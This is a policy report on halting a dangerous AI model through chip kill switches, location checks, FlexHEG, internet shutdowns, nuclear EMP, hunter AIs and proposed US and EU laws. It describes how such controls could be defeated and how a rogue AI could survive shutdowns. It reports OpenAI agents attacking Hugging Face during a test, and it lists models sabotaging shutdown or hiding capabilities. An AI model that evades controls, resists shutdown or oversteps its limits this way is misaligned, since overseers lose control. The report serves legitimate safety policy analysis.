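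Suppose the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds. The signal travelled both ways, so each leg took at most 5 milliseconds. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so the chip is within 1,500 km. Light travels at about two-thirds of that speed in optical fibre, which lowers the limit to roughly 1,000 km.

If the landmark server is in Kuala Lumpur, even the looser limit shows that the chip is not in mainland China or on Hainan, which is nearly 1,900 km away. But a slow reply doesn't show that the chip is abroad, because cables take indirect routes and busy equipment adds delay. Each millisecond of unexplained delay in the round trip adds 100 km to the radius of the circle the chip could be in, if the signal travels through fibre. Using several landmarks narrows the area, because the chip must be inside all of their circles. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*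 cites research that found fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide.

Estimates of the method's accuracy vary. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that supports a law on chip tracking, gives about 50 miles. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University puts it at 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A circle with a 20-mile radius covers more than 3,000 square kilometres. The check would narrow a search to one city, but in northern Virginia a circle that size would contain many data centres, and the check can't distinguish between neighbouring ones or show who is using the chip.

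A chip maker could add a geofence so that a smuggled chip stops working when it fails a location check. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a geofence as a limit on what a chip does inside or outside a set boundary. A geofence could halt a model everywhere only if someone could change the boundary after the chips were sold.

### Limits on links between chips

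Chipmakers could also limit how many chips can work together at full speed. In 2024, RAND researchers described a version they called a "fixed set". The chips in an approved group recognise one another cryptographically and exchange data freely, but their links to any other chip are slow or blocked.

A limit on how many chips can be linked together would mainly restrict training, which can use tens of thousands of chips at once, because running a model takes far fewer. The compressed version of Mistral Large 4 fits on four B200 chips, so a limit of eight wouldn't affect it. A limit of one would stop that copy from running across four chips, though the owner could still run it very slowly by keeping most of the weights in ordinary memory. Somebody would also need the power to tighten the limit on chips that customers had already bought, and that power would make the limit a kill switch for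 large models.

### FlexHEG: a second processor that enforces rules

The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure that holds one or more AI chips, their memory and a separate "guarantee processor". Everything that enters or leaves the chip passes through this processor, which can read the data, the instructions and some of the chip's internal state. It can also encrypt and sign data, so an inspector could check a claim about the chip's work without seeing the work. Ideally, the processor's design would be open so that buyers could check it for hidden functions.

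Enforcing rules is optional in this design. If the owner or a government wanted a halt function, the people in charge might sign a new rule and send it to every guarantee processor. Each processor would check the signatures, then block the forbidden work. This could take seconds on connected machines. A disconnected machine would never receive the rule, so it would also need an expiring licence.

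Of these proposals, only FlexHEG could in principle stop one model without stopping other work on the same chip, because its guarantee processor can read the weights as they load. The processor would have to identify the model, including compressed and fine-tuned versions, and nobody appears to have shown a reliable way to do that from inside a chip.

| Mechanism | Could it stop a running model? | Main condition |
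|---|---|---|
| Expiring licence | Yes, with everything else on the chip | The licensing body refuses renewal |
| Attestation | No, though it can help block a restart | The owner keeps the chip connected |
| Location check | No | Landmark servers are close enough |
| Geofence | Yes, on chips outside the boundary | The location check is reliable |
| Link limit | Only a model that needs more chips than the limit allows | Somebody can tighten the limit after the sale |
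| FlexHEG | Yes, if its rules include a halt | New hardware surrounds the chip |

### What exists so far

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) graded how ready these and other measures were in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. The three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit that wants an "off switch" for advanced AI. "High" meant that no technological hurdles remained, and "medium" meant that real use would take significant effort. "Low" meant that a measure had no working prototype and that important parts of it were undefined.

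They gave low grades for readiness to location tracking in hardware, hardware that monitors or restricts use, and checks that new chips contain the required mechanism. They gave high grades to tracking shipments and restricting chips at the data-centre level, but both of these require someone to know where the chips are. By these grades, the measures that could reach a hidden server were the least ready.

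The grade for location tracking is now out of date. Transformer reports a successful demonstration on NVIDIA's H100 chips. In December 2025 NVIDIA announced optional monitoring software for customers. According to a Reuters report covered in PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech that uses the 'confidential computing capabilities'*, the software could estimate which country a chip was in from the delay in reaching NVIDIA's servers. The software became a service called Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026, when the service already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, NVIDIA said it would require it for "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States.

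This deployment is real but small. If all 100,000 chips were B200s, their servers would draw about 175 MW, less than a fifth of what the computing equipment at Colossus 2 draws. Voltgrid News points out that NVIDIA has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to companies that refuse. Attestation works only on Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200, and on the newer Vera Rubin. The service can monitor older Hopper chips, such as the H100, but doesn't offer attestation for them.

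Controls that stop a chip are much less developed. NVIDIA's vGPU software, which lets several virtual machines share one graphics processor, already works a little like an expiring licence, because it gradually slows down if it can't obtain a licence. But the check is in the software, and an owner can run the same chip without it. No published test appears to show a data-centre accelerator that stops by itself when a licence runs out, or a complete FlexHEG device running a large model. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes ways to build a FlexHEG device, including hardware inside the chip, additions to existing accelerators and changes to firmware alone. The low grade for hardware that restricts use still looks about right.

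### When the owner is the opponent

Chip security normally protects an owner from outsiders, but in a forced halt the owner may be the one trying to defeat the control, with physical access to the chip and months to work on it.

The most serious weakness is the key inside the chip. Anyone who extracts it can sign false statements, such as making a chip in one country appear to be in another. Voltgrid News repeats a warning that well-resourced adversaries could do this. Academic researchers came close to showing it in October 2025, when the TEE.fail project extracted signing keys from fully updated servers with equipment that cost under $1,000. The keys belonged to the main processors, not the GPUs, but the researchers showed that they could also use them to undermine NVIDIA's attestation. The attack required physical access to the machine, which a smuggler would have.

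In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying a GPU by small physical differences in its hardware, because these are harder to copy than a key. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. A real system would have to tell apart millions of chips as they aged and changed temperature.

Defeating a licence is probably harder than faking a location, because the attacker has to change what the chip does, not just what it reports. Engineers could spread many independent checks across the chip, so that bypassing one would leave the others working. A skilled enough attacker might still defeat them all, but if each chip took a specialist a day to unlock, a site with 10,000 chips would need 10,000 days of skilled work. A flaw that could be exploited remotely through software would be far worse, because one person could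 then unlock every chip of that type.

### The chips already sold

A new control works only on chips that have it. Suppose that every new chip has it from a certain day, and that the world's installed computing power grows 2.5-fold a year. If none of the older chips wear out, they will still provide 40% of the total after one year, 16% after two and about 6% after three.

The growth rate fits Epoch AI's latest estimate, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That estimate is for sales, but the installed total grows at nearly the same rate once sales have grown steadily for several years.

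Newer chips are also better at running models, so the older ones may matter less than these shares suggest. Epoch AI also estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. At that pace, older chips would provide 22% of this capacity after one year and 5% after two, though Epoch expects growth to slow.

A falling share can be falsely reassuring, because the number of older chips hasn't fallen. The 16% without the control after two years are all the chips that existed at the start. Those two years begin only when every new chip has the control, which could be years after a government asks for it. If designing and producing the new chips takes two years, the stock without the control will by then be more than six times as large as it is today.

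The calculation also holds only if every chipmaker takes part. If companies that supply a fifth of new computing power refused, about a third of the world's total would lack the control after two years, and that share would never fall below a fifth. The rules also seem likely to leave out gaming cards, which would raise the share further.

Updates could add some controls to some of the chips already in use. James Petrie, who used to write firmware at Intel, told AI Frontiers that a location check would not take NVIDIA much work, because the chips already have the hardware to communicate. An update would help most with honest owners, because a smuggler would decline it unless the chip became useless without it. NVIDIA also can't push an update to a machine that stays offline. Adding a FlexHEG enclosure to an existing server is harder still, because someone would have to visit the server, and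 that person could also switch it off.

### The argument over kill switches

Supporters of these controls point out that the alternatives all require someone to find the machine. Barnett and colleagues argue that authorities must know where AI hardware is before they can inspect it or shut it down, and that tracking it will get harder the longer they wait. An expiring licence would stop even chips that nobody could find. The technology takes years to spread, so it would come too late if introduced only in an emergency.

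Smuggling gives governments a more immediate reason to want controls built into AI chips. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting NVIDIA chips to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he had come to recognise that no company could stop the smuggling alone.

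NVIDIA has long opposed kill switches. The dispute became public in the summer of 2025, when China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chip had a backdoor. NVIDIA had designed the H20, a less powerful accelerator, for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. Two months before the summons, American lawmakers had proposed tracking for exported chips. Chinese officials warned NVIDIA against tracking features as well as backdoors, according to Vietnam Star.

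NVIDIA replied in August that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). It argued that a built-in switch would be a single point of failure that hackers or hostile governments could find and use. Its main historical example was the Clipper chip, a 1993 US government design meant to encrypt phone calls while giving officials access to spare keys. Researchers found flaws that undermined the system. NVIDIA also rejected the comparison with phones that can be found or wiped remotely, because the phone's owner controls that function.

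The company had a commercial reason to say this, because it wanted to keep selling in China. The objection is still a serious one for a licence system. If every chip depends on one body's signature, a mistake, a cyberattack or a political decision at that body can stop hospitals and banks as well as AI companies. In Google's 2025 outage, one bad record crashed the permission checks in every region, which suggests how fast such a mistake could spread.

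NVIDIA's objection is much weaker against a location check, which doesn't interfere with the chip's work. NVIDIA now requires one from some of its customers. The company was also objecting partly to secret backdoors, whereas the proposals here would be public, and FlexHEG would be open to inspection. Publishing the design lets outsiders look for flaws, but it doesn't change who holds the keys.

The harm a thief could do with a stolen signing key depends on the design. If chips needed expiring licences to run, the thief could issue valid licences and keep banned chips running indefinitely, but would also have to block the licensing service to stop other people's chips. If chips obeyed a remote "stop" command, the thief could switch off every chip that received the command. Expiring licences are therefore safer if the key is stolen, although a service outage does more harm with them than with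 stop commands.

The licensing body could reduce both risks by splitting its authority among, say, five organisations and requiring signatures from any three. A thief with two keys could not issue licences, and the body could still issue them if two keys were lost. But three organisations acting together, or a government that controlled three of them, could stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

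Foreign buyers have good reason to worry that Washington could use a switch in the chips on its own. In June 2026 a US order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from customers worldwide, and a switch in the chips would extend that power to every program that ran on them. Some governments would respond by buying chips from makers without the control, and each that did would make it less useful in a halt. Its designers therefore need to convince foreign buyers that Washington can't use it alone. Giving control to a group of signatories from several countries might reassure them, but rival governments would then have to agree quickly in an emergency.

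### Where the Chip Security Act stands

The US Congress is considering a narrower measure, the Chip Security Act. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. Senators planned to add it to the annual defence bill, according to a July news item posted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). It was still under consideration for that bill in mid-November. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, expected the final text in December. As of early December, the act had not become law.

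The Chip Security Act would help officials find chips but not shut them down. It would require a way to tell whether someone has illegally diverted an exported chip. A July 2025 draft published by the House Rules Committee, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists four options: periodic inspections, certificates from an American company that controls the chips, location checks by landmark server, or another mechanism that the Commerce Department accepts. Rehman, who has no legal training, notes that one of these would be enough. She also objects that "periodic" inspections could be predictable, which would give a smuggler time to move the chips.

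Supporters have been careful to distinguish the bill from kill switches. According to the text quoted by the Center for AI Safety, nothing in the bill requires a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The requirement would apply only to chips that go to or move within foreign countries, so the accelerators at Colossus 2 and other large American sites would be exempt.

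In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts NVIDIA among its members, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him that tracking was feasible. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) quotes him describing their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to a request to confirm it. Foster's account is easy to believe given the spread of Fleet Intelligence.

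The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement. If Congress passes it this month and the department takes the full year, exporters could keep shipping chips without the mechanism until late 2027. At the current growth rate, the world would by then have about 2.5 times its current AI computing power.

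## Shutting down the internet or disabling hardware worldwide

Chip controls would take years to spread, so if a dangerous model were already running worldwide, governments would have to use the tools they already had. People who discuss this case often suggest turning off the internet or destroying the hardware remotely. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines both ideas and a third, releasing other AI programs to remove the dangerous one.

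Vermeer considered an extreme case in which an AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat to people in general and to the survival of the US government. He looked only for responses that the United States could carry out alone, quickly and worldwide. This ruled out cutting power to data centres, which works on one place at a time, and bombing power stations or computing sites, which he thought would be hard to do everywhere. He concluded that none of the three options he examined was likely to be reliable.

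### Routes, names and cables

The internet consists of many thousands of separately run networks. Each has its own blocks of numerical addresses, and its routers use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to neighbouring networks which addresses they can reach. The neighbours pass these announcements on, so a router in Brazil can work out where to send data for Japan. If a network withdraws its announcements, data from other networks can no longer reach it, even though its computers still work.

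A small number of very large carriers, known as Tier 1 networks, connect the internet's other networks. Vermeer expects that if they all withdrew their routing announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. The US government might be able to force the American carriers to do this, which could isolate the United States, but he thinks most of the others are based abroad. Nobody publishes a definitive list of Tier 1 networks. Automatic monitoring systems would also detect such a large change and might reverse it.

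Forging or cancelling certificates could be a quicker way to disrupt internet routing. A security extension called BGPsec lets networks check routing announcements against cryptographic certificates, which trace back to five regional registries. Someone who controlled the certificates could cancel those of the big carriers, and any network that checks would then reject the carriers' announcements. But few networks check, and in a small 2022 survey that Vermeer cites, only 15% of respondents had even reviewed or tried a test version of BGPsec.

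The name system looks like an easier target, because the United States has more control over it. Twelve organisations operate the 13 root servers at the top of the system. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Each root server has copies in many places, nearly 2,000 across all 13, so an operator would have to switch off all of its own copies.

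Even then, most names would keep working for about a day. Internet providers store the answers to earlier lookups and don't contact the root servers again until those answers expire. Many network administrators also keep a copy of the root servers' main file. The file is only a couple of megabytes, so an AI with hundreds of gigabytes of weights could easily keep a copy too. It could also store the numerical addresses of its other copies, so that it wouldn't need to look up names at all. Vermeer calls the name system "a solution to a human problem", and losing it would disrupt people more than it would disrupt a capable AI.

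The remaining approach is to disconnect cables. Networks exchange traffic in more than 1,500 buildings called exchange points. More than 600 submarine cables are in use or planned, and they carry over 99% of the traffic between continents. Vermeer thinks that physically disconnecting all of this quickly enough to be useful would be impossible. Thousands of people would have to unplug equipment at hundreds of sites, and satellites and big technology companies' private links would still work. Rosenfeld's proposed circuit breakers would speed this up, but somebody would have to install them first.

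A few exchange points matter far more than the rest, including those in São Paulo, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, London and northern Virginia. Vermeer estimates that disabling the top 10 to 20, along with important groups of cables, would disrupt a significant majority of internet traffic. But the share of traffic disrupted is a poor measure of the effect on an AI, because much internet traffic is video, and copies of a model could exchange short messages over whatever capacity was left.

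### What happened when governments cut off whole countries

Nobody has shut down the global internet, but several governments have disconnected their own countries. Egypt and Iran are the best-measured cases.

| Shutdown | Time to take effect | Lowest connectivity | What stayed online | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, January 2011 | 20 minutes for most routes | 1% of test messages got a reply, against 16–17% normally | The stock exchange and two banks, for almost four days | 5½ days |
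| Iran, November 2019 | 12 hours | 4% of normal | The domestic network, for most people | About a week |
| Iran, June 2025 | Not reported | About 10% of normal traffic | Approved services, and people who got round the block | About 2 days |
| Iran, January 2026 | 2 h 15 min | Under 0.01% of earlier peak traffic | Almost nothing at first | Nearly 3 weeks |
| Iran, February 2026 | About a day | Well under 1% of earlier traffic | The domestic network and a few approved users | 87 days |

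Egypt's government seems to have shut down the country's internet by telephoning providers. Scientific American reported that five large providers disconnected one after another, about three minutes apart, as if each had received a call. Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues reconstructed the shutdown from routing records and other measurements in *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship*. According to a summary of the study by Lantern, a maker of anti-censorship software, about 2,500 of Egypt's 2,928 visible blocks of addresses disappeared within 20 minutes. When the government relented, the routes came back in less than half an hour.

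Iran's first national shutdown was slower. NetBlocks (2019), which monitors internet access worldwide, recorded twelve hours of step-by-step disconnection before connectivity fell to 7% of normal and then stayed at 4–5% for days.

The Iranian government has since found a faster method. Almost all of the country's international traffic passes through a gateway that a state company runs. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) found that in 2026 the company left 80–88% of Iran's address blocks announced to the world and discarded the data at the gateway. The country would therefore have looked online to anyone who watched only the routing system.

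Belson (2026) reports in *What we know about Iran’s Internet shutdown* that on 8 January 2026, during mass protests, Iran's internet traffic fell by nearly 90% between 16:30 and 17:00 UTC and reached practically zero at about 18:45. The shutdown appears to have been rushed. Aceto, Persico and Pescapè (2026) report in *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* that the authorities also disabled the domestic network, landlines and the special SIM cards that give favoured users better access.

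The authorities were more selective when they cut the country off again on 28 February, after the United States and Israel attacked. According to IODA's *From War to Sovereignty* (2026), they kept the domestic network running and in April introduced "Internet Pro", which gave officials and approved businesses access to the global internet. Some mobile network equipment, the state's own backbone and some hosting companies, where a copy of a model might be running, also remained reachable from abroad.

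Service came back only partly. Cloudflare (2026), whose network carries a large share of the world's web traffic, measured traffic on 26 May peaking at 40% of the year's highest level. Two days later, traffic was at about 60% of its level before the January shutdown, according to figures from the monitoring company Kentik cited by Filterwatch (2026).

These shutdowns show that a government can disconnect a country within hours if the country's traffic passes through one gateway or a few companies that follow its orders. The world as a whole has no such gateway. Even in Iran, which has one, satellite links are becoming a way around it. According to *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026), the deputy communications minister said that month that if Starlink terminals became widespread, the state could no longer cut off the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the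 electricity instead.

### What disconnection cost

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated that Egypt's internet shutdown cost about $90 million, or $18 million a day, according to AP's *Egypt internet clampdown cost $90 mln, OECD says* (2011). *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (Factnameh, 2026) puts Iran's loss at about $40 million a day. At that rate, the 87-day shutdown cost about $3.5 billion.

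Factnameh assumed that the digital economy makes up 4% of Iran's output of roughly $1 billion a day and that a shutdown affects the whole digital economy. This method is crude because some online businesses could still operate on the domestic network, while factories and shops outside the digital economy also lost money. A former head of Iran's Chamber of Commerce put the cost of the week-long 2019 shutdown at $1.5 billion, according to the Atlantic Council, which is about five times Factnameh's estimate per day.

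The world produces about $330 billion a day, so a global shutdown would cost about $13 billion a day by Factnameh's method. The real figure would be much higher because a global shutdown would also disrupt the foreign banks, suppliers and cloud companies that Egypt and Iran could still rely on during their shutdowns.

### The copies keep running

Vermeer's main objection to an internet shutdown is that it would "contain, but not eradicate" the AI. A copy in a data centre would still have its accelerators, electricity and weights. Similarly, in Egypt, some computers infected with ordinary malware kept sending out traffic in search of new victims even after providers had withdrawn the routes to them, according to Lantern's summary. Withdrawing a route stops data from reaching a machine, but the machine can still send data unless somebody also filters outgoing traffic.

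Disconnection also takes away most of the tools people would use to stop the copies. Engineers need a network to change an orchestrator's settings in another region. Phone makers need one to send an update that deletes a model, and cloud companies need one to find out which customers are running it. Many telephone systems now use internet technology, so phoning a data centre might fail too. During the January shutdown, Iranians could make landline calls only intermittently.

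Chips with expiring licences would stop without any command, but none are in general use.

Governments could try to keep some links open for the people running the response, as Iran did for its officials. That requires a list of approved users and separate equipment, which Iran spent years building. The approved network would also have to be free of copies of the model, because any copy on it would have a better connection than most of the people looking for it.

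### Could a partial cut buy time?

A partial shutdown could still slow the spread of new copies, because the weights of a large model take much longer to send than a message. At 10 gigabits a second, 1,000 GB of weights takes about 13 minutes. Egypt's providers removed most routes in 20 minutes, which would have left time for one such transfer. Iran's January shutdown took 2 hours and 15 minutes, long enough for ten transfers at full speed, though traffic had fallen by nearly 90% after the first half hour.

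Once the cut is complete, moving the same file over a leftover link with one megabit a second to spare would take about three months. The cut could therefore keep a large model out of countries it hadn't reached. Small models are harder to contain, since a 3.9 GB model like Bonsai-27B would get through the same link in less than nine hours.

Disconnection would also separate agents from models in other countries, and could break up a model whose parts run on home computers in different countries. Copies on the same domestic network could keep working together.

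Stopping messages between complete copies is much less realistic. Bitcoin payments, which are typically a few hundred bytes, give some idea of how small messages get through. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026) reports that activity fell to roughly 20% of its usual level near the start of the February shutdown, then climbed past 75% by the end, while internet traffic stayed below 1%. The data can't show whether ordinary households were connected, and some payments may have come from companies with servers abroad. Still, the recovery suggests that a determined user can do a lot with very little network capacity.

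Vermeer is pessimistic partly because he assumes a very capable opponent. At each step, he asks whether the AI could find another route, use numerical addresses or set up its own network. An AI that threatened civilisation probably could, but a less capable one might not. OpenAI's agents in July, for example, depended on ordinary internet access to reach Hugging Face. Blocking selected routes for a few days might be enough to stop an AI like that, with far less disruption than shutting down everything.

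The time gained by shutting down the internet is useful only if people spend it switching machines off. They would need a list of likely sites, teams who could travel to them, and radios or satellite phones that worked without the internet. A government without these would suffer the damage from each day of the shutdown and find the same copies of the AI running at the end.

The requirement that the United States act alone also rules out the most practical way to shut down the internet. If many governments agreed beforehand, each could disconnect its own networks, as Egypt and Iran did. But governments that could agree on this could also agree to cut the power to data centres, which would stop the copies there instead of isolating them. Vermeer concludes that planning with other countries before a crisis would make local and national responses possible, and that these would probably work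 better than one country's attempt to act everywhere.

### A nuclear pulse from space

The most drastic option is to destroy electronics with nuclear weapons. When a warhead explodes too high for the blast to reach the ground, its burst of gamma rays still knocks electrons out of the air below, creating an electromagnetic pulse. The very fast first part of the pulse causes sudden high voltages in wires and circuits. A later, slower part mainly affects long power lines.

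Near the point below the explosion, the fast pulse can reach 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimetre piece of metal. That could destroy small components connected to it. A bigger warhead doesn't help much, because the field stops growing beyond a certain explosion size.

The pulse from a single explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area gets less than half the peak strength. Only about 100,000 square kilometres, slightly more than the area of Portugal, gets more than three quarters of it. Exploding the warhead higher up spreads the pulse over a wider area but weakens it.

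Vermeer uses these figures to estimate how many warheads a worldwide attack would need. The world has about 150 million square kilometres of land. If each explosion affects 100,000 square kilometres, covering a tenth of that land would take about 150 explosions. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100. The real numbers would be higher, because the areas of strong field would have to overlap to leave no gaps. The explosions would also have to be spaced out in time to let the atmosphere recover, and nobody knows how long that takes.

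The United States has several thousand warheads, so it could supply 150, but it is much less clear that they would break the right machines. A building with metal walls and no windows reduces the field inside to a tenth of its strength outside, so a centimetre of metal inside would pick up 50 volts instead of 500. Masonry and concrete also weaken the field, though less. Many data centres are large, nearly windowless buildings, and modern electronics often have some protection against static electricity. Vermeer thinks nobody could know the true effect without setting off a real pulse.

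The electricity grid is more vulnerable, because long wires pick up more energy. A pulse could knock out the power but leave many servers undamaged. Data centres with working generators would have 12 to 48 hours of fuel, while homes, water pumps and most businesses nearby would lose power at once. Fuel deliveries would probably fail too, and many sites would eventually shut down. By then, the people trying to deal with the AI would have lost their own electricity, computers and communications. If the AI had backups or well-shielded machines, it might recover before they did.

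Other countries might also respond with nuclear weapons. Vermeer points out that, without prior agreement, American missiles heading for their territory would look exactly like the start of a nuclear war. He doubts that the conditions for a worldwide pulse could ever be met. A pulse over a few known data centres would need far fewer warheads, but anyone who knows where the data centres are can cut their power instead.

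### Sending AI after AI

Vermeer considers two kinds of AI tool. "Digital vermin", an idea he credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up computing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. A "hunter/killer" AI would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. He thinks these tools are more likely to work than a pulse or an internet shutdown, but he calls them highly speculative.

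The defenders could run a hunter on whole data centres, which would give them an advantage over an AI that had to break into computers and was short of hardware. But a hunter free enough to beat a clever opponent might be hard to control, and limiting it might make it lose. Digital vermin would also take computing power from everyone else using the machines they entered. Vermeer suggests giving them an off switch, but notes that the rogue AI might find and use it.

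He also suggests sending in the tools first and then shutting down the internet, so that any surviving copies can't spread. The timing would be difficult, because the tools can only reach machines that are online. If they missed a copy before the shutdown, somebody would have to find that machine and switch it off by hand.

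## Ordering a halt, proving it and bearing its cost

A developer can switch off its own model whenever it likes, but a government needs the legal power to make the developer do so and a way to check that it has. In July, OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down every workload of the model family behind the attack on Hugging Face, but six days later they found another checkpoint still in use.

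### The power Washington used in June

The US government has already forced one withdrawal under export law, when a private letter from the Commerce Department took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The letter relied on a 2018 law about emerging technologies and a rule about foreign military intelligence.

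It is doubtful that those laws reach that far. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department advised companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export if no code or technology was transferred. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Commerce often sends such letters to chip companies about particular buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026), but the breadth of this one was unprecedented.

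Ted Lieu, who introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Nathaniel Moran, calls the order "a blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies" in *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026). As a trade measure, the order also covered only access to the models, not the running copies of them.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), Lieu and Moran's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create a power designed for AI. It would require large AI companies to keep the ability to stop inference, cut off all users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules within 90 days of enactment and would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

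The bill applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. It covers a system only if the company sells access to it and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. This revenue test could exempt every new model. For example, Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so the company earned nothing from the model in 2025. The department could avoid this by treating all Claude models as one technology, but the bill doesn't settle whether they count as one.

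Before ordering a halt, the Secretary of Homeland Security must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. This means that a system has done at least one of the following:

- sabotaged an instruction to shut it down
- hidden a capability, intention or action from the people or programs monitoring it
- pursued a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend
- behaved in an unintended way that killed at least ten people or did at least $100 million of damage.

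The company would then have to preserve the weights and monitoring data, warn users and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would have to verify this through an audit, remote data, an inspection or some other forensic review. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. It could also go to a federal appeals court.

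A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, and other violations could bring fines of up to $2 million a day. For a company that only just met the revenue test, $20 million is about 15 times the system's daily revenue. A company earning $30 billion a year from its models would take in $82 million a day, so it could pay the full fine and keep three-quarters of that revenue. Fines also require a hearing first. The Attorney General could seek a court order, which would probably put more pressure on a very large company.

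The bill sets no deadline in hours for completing a halt. It also has no procedure for ending an order or approving a restart.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. Otherwise the bill lapses and someone has to reintroduce it. Its chances may improve then, because Democrats will control the House and Lieu will be their fourth-ranking member there.

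### Would it have covered the July incident?

Lieu introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The bill's definitions fit the incident badly, and he can't have written them with it in mind, because the draft on his website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in.

| The bill's test | What happened in July | Result |
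|---|---|---|
| Computing worth over $100 million | The internal model was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol | Probably met |
| The company sells access to the system | The internal model had no customers, but GPT-5.6 Sol did | Not met for the internal model |
| $500 million in revenue the year before | The internal model earned nothing | Not met for the internal model |
| An incident outside structured testing | The agents were taking a test but attacked a real company | Open to argument |

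The bill might still cover the version of GPT-5.6 Sol that took part, if the department treated that version as the same technology as the product on sale. Even then, it would not cover the model responsible for most of the activity.

Whether the exception for testing applies is harder to judge. The bill defines red-teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws) as testing in "a controlled environment". The department could argue that the agents left that environment when they reached the internet. OpenAI could reply that the exception also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define, and that the agents were still working on their test when they attacked Hugging Face. Congress could remove this ambiguity by ending the exception as soon as a system affects anything outside the test. The department couldn't make that change itself, because the bill lets it update the definitions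 of companies and technology but not of incidents.

The reporting deadline is also too late for an emergency. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. OpenAI realised on 20 July that the attackers were its own agents, so its report would have been due on 4 August, six days after staff shut down the last known checkpoint.

Lieu also cites the June order as a reason to pass the bill, but the bill probably wouldn't have covered that case either. Amazon's researchers had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model hadn't escaped anyone's control, and nobody has reported that it caused $100 million of damage.

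Open-weight models mostly fall outside the bill. A developer that only publishes weights doesn't sell access to a running model, and people who use an open-weight model at home are exempt. The bill would cover a hosting company only if it earned $500 million from the model. It might cover a developer that both publishes weights and sells access, but that developer could stop only the copies on its own servers. When the department updates the definitions, it would have to consider how companies make weights available, so it could extend the bill to more companies later.

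### Powers in Europe and Britain

*Article 93* of the EU's AI Act already allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict a general-purpose model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Next Web reports that this power took effect on 2 August 2026. Under *Article 101*, a provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

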